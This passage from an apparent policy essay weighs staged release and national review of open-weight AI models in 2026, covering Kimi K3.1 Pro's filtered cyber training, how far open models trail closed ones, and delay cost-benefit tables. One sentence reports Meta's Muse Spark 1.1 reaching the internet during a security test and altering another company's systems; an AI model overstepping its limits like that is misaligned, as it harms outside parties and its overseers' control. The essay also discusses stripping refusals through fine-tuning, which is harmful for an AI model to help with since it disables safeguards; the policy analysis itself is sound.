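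These results are good evidence of how K3 compares with existing models. It was clearly more capable than the models attackers could already download and far less capable than the closed models. The results are weaker evidence about hostile fine-tuning, because the institutes tested the model as Moonshot hosted it and reported no further training. They could run only some of their usual tests on Moonshot's service, and K3's overall rating rests on a single benchmark. The institutes also could not have stopped the release if the scores had been alarming, since Moonshot is in Beijing.

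### Publishing in stages

Moonshot's gap between hosting a model and publishing its weights is a simple form of staged release. A fuller version would also give the weights to a few vetted organisations for a period before publishing them. Özcan and colleagues suggest that the weights of some of the most advanced models might only ever be released to verified users with approved purposes.

| Stage | What it teaches | What the developer can still do |
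|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | How people try to misuse the model, and which bypasses they find | Block users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model |
| Vetted holders with marked copies | What outside experts can make the model do by further training | Stop sending copies and trace a leak |
| Publication | How everybody else uses it | Warn people and help defenders |

Hosted use reveals only part of the danger, because people with serious criminal plans may avoid a service that keeps logs. Vetted holders of the weights can find much of what hosted use misses, but each one is another possible source of a leak. If 50 holders each had a 2 per cent yearly chance of leaking, as in the earlier example, the chance of a leak within a month would be about 8 per cent. With ten holders it would be under 2 per cent. If the weights leak at this stage, it is too late to decide against publishing them,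 as Meta found with LLaMA. Testers who can work on the developer's machines should do so rather than hold their own copies.

Releasing a model in stages helps only if a bad result at one stage can stop the next. When Moonshot launched the hosted version of K3, it also announced when it would publish the weights, and it did the same for K3's successor. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted on 23 October that the new model was available through Moonshot's API and that the company had promised to release the weights by 4 November. Twelve days is enough to run a set of hacking tests, but probably not to train the model for hostile purposes, study the results and argue about them. A developer could instead announce the tests that the model has to pass and leave the date open.

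### How far open models trail

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier on one general index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

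Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. CAISI, the American institute, judged GLM-5.2 comparable to a US model about six months older, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private figure is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

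The gap is also wider for people with little hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports figures from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. In those figures, the best open model of any size scored three points below the leader on a general index, while the best open model that can run on a single chip scored 23 points below.

These figures cover only released models. Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

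### Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro safer by removing cyber-related material from its training text and practice tasks, while keeping general programming. The model scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained with that material.

That is a real reduction. If the score counts successful attacks, the filtered model failed on 19 per cent of tasks instead of 9.5. But the company said that it still outperformed its predecessor at hacking. General programming skill probably carries over to hacking.

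Leaving material out of the training data has one clear advantage over teaching a model to refuse: someone who strips out refusals recovers a skill the model already has, whereas a missing skill needs new training. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much training, which is the important question. To find out, a reviewer would train the filtered model on public examples of attacks and measure how much it costs to get back to 90 per cent.

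Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This promise is weaker than it sounds, because the frontier is set by closed models, which come with filters, logs and account bans. A published model could stay below that frontier and still be the strongest hacking tool that criminals can run without supervision.

### The argument over open weights in 2026

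The dispute intensified in July, when officials in Washington were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both raised these models with policymakers. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive shared an open letter from 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* in the newsletter genaiassembling. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to free ones. In August the administration left open models out of its voluntary review. The 2025 rule, since rescinded, had also left them out of its licensing requirements.

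MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, accepts that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks it makes no sense to exclude them from the review. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt it from the same testing. This argument is hard to rebut. If anything, version 1.2 needs more careful testing, because Meta cannot withdraw the weights once they are published.

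MacCarthy is less convincing on removed safeguards. MacCarthy and Gomes both note that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning. That is true, but a provider that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and cancel the job.

A review that can end in refusal needs a way to enforce the refusal. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control at publication, and that export controls can still work afterwards, but only at the right chokepoints. The most plausible chokepoints are companies that many users depend on. MacCarthy names download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all within reach of US law. The industry letter partly supports this, as its signatories observed that people will ordinarily reach the largest models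 through specialised hosts, which can check customers, keep logs and limit requests.

So the two sides roughly agree on where control is possible. As with a leaked model, a rule for hosts would restrain businesses and casual users much more than foreign hosts or determined criminal groups.

Gomes warns that if governments limit open models without offering an alternative, users will move to unapproved tools, foreign clouds and providers outside Western rules, where nobody can audit them. Gomes would prefer to build checks into the chips, so that a model could circulate widely while the hardware kept a verifiable record of large training runs, but admits that older chips without these checks would stay in use for years.

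The evidence for this displacement is only suggestive. Gomes cites a Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff used prohibited AI tools, but that survey concerns office rules. The reaction to the Anthropic order of June 2026 is more relevant. Lawfare reports that a leading Japanese laboratory advertised its model as free of export-control risk, and that even the US defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open weights. In mid-2026, Chinese models already handled about 61 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Price explains much of that share, so American policy is not the only cause. But if the US refused to let American firms publish weights, those users would be left with Chinese models and no American alternative.

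### What a few months' delay is worth

The strongest objection to a national review is that a foreign developer will soon publish an equal model, or already has. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December with a score of 323 on Raschka's index, four weeks after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro with a score of 337. US officials would have protected nobody by blocking Ergo over its general ability.

The situation would be different for an American developer that wanted to publish a model as strong as the best closed ones. An objection would delay public access to that level of capability by roughly the time foreign open models take to catch up, which is two to six months on most of the estimates above. The benefit depends on what defenders do during the delay. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and defenders with hosted access fix the same share of the remaining flaws each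 month until an equal model becomes public.

| An equal model becomes public after | Flaws left if defenders fix 5% a month | Flaws left if they fix 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 months | 900 | 640 |
| 4 months | 810 | 410 |
| 6 months | 740 | 260 |

The slower column may be closer to reality. In Project Glasswing, confirmed flaws made up only about a tenth of the serious ones reported, and somebody still has to repair them. Publishing repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which the open model GLM 5.3 used security fixes visible in Firefox's published code to create working attacks before users had received the update. To make good use of a delay, defenders therefore have to deliver repairs quickly as well as write them.

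Delaying publication withholds benefits from everyone who would have used the weights properly. Suppose, using invented figures, that publication would add $30 million a month in expected harm and $20 million a month in benefits that hosted access can't provide. A three-month delay would then prevent $90 million in expected harm and forgo $60 million in benefits. If the harm were only $15 million a month, a delay of any length would forgo more in benefits than it prevented in harm. A longer delay increases both the gain from a good objection and the loss from a bad one.

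Nobody can undo publication, which is the best argument for restriction, but the same reasoning weakens that argument. If a rival would publish an equal model in three months, publishing today brings the harm forward by three months rather than adding harm that would otherwise never have happened.

Both calculations assume that the rival publishes, which is less certain than it was. Moonshot chose to hold back some hacking skill. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off its open models, though it is not doing so now. If it did, Ergo would be the best open model on Raschka's figures, and the gap would widen from about three months to nearly six. Catching up may also depend on American models.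 In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3. A laboratory that could download a frontier model's weights would not need to collect answers through false accounts, so publishing would itself shorten the lag.

Officials should therefore be able to block publication only if the model, after hostile fine-tuning, is clearly more dangerous than every published model, and they should lift the block once anyone publishes an equally dangerous one. This limit would also help the government defend the delay against a free-speech challenge. Testers would have to examine each strong new open model as it appears, but the two institutes needed only a week to produce an initial assessment of Kimi K3.
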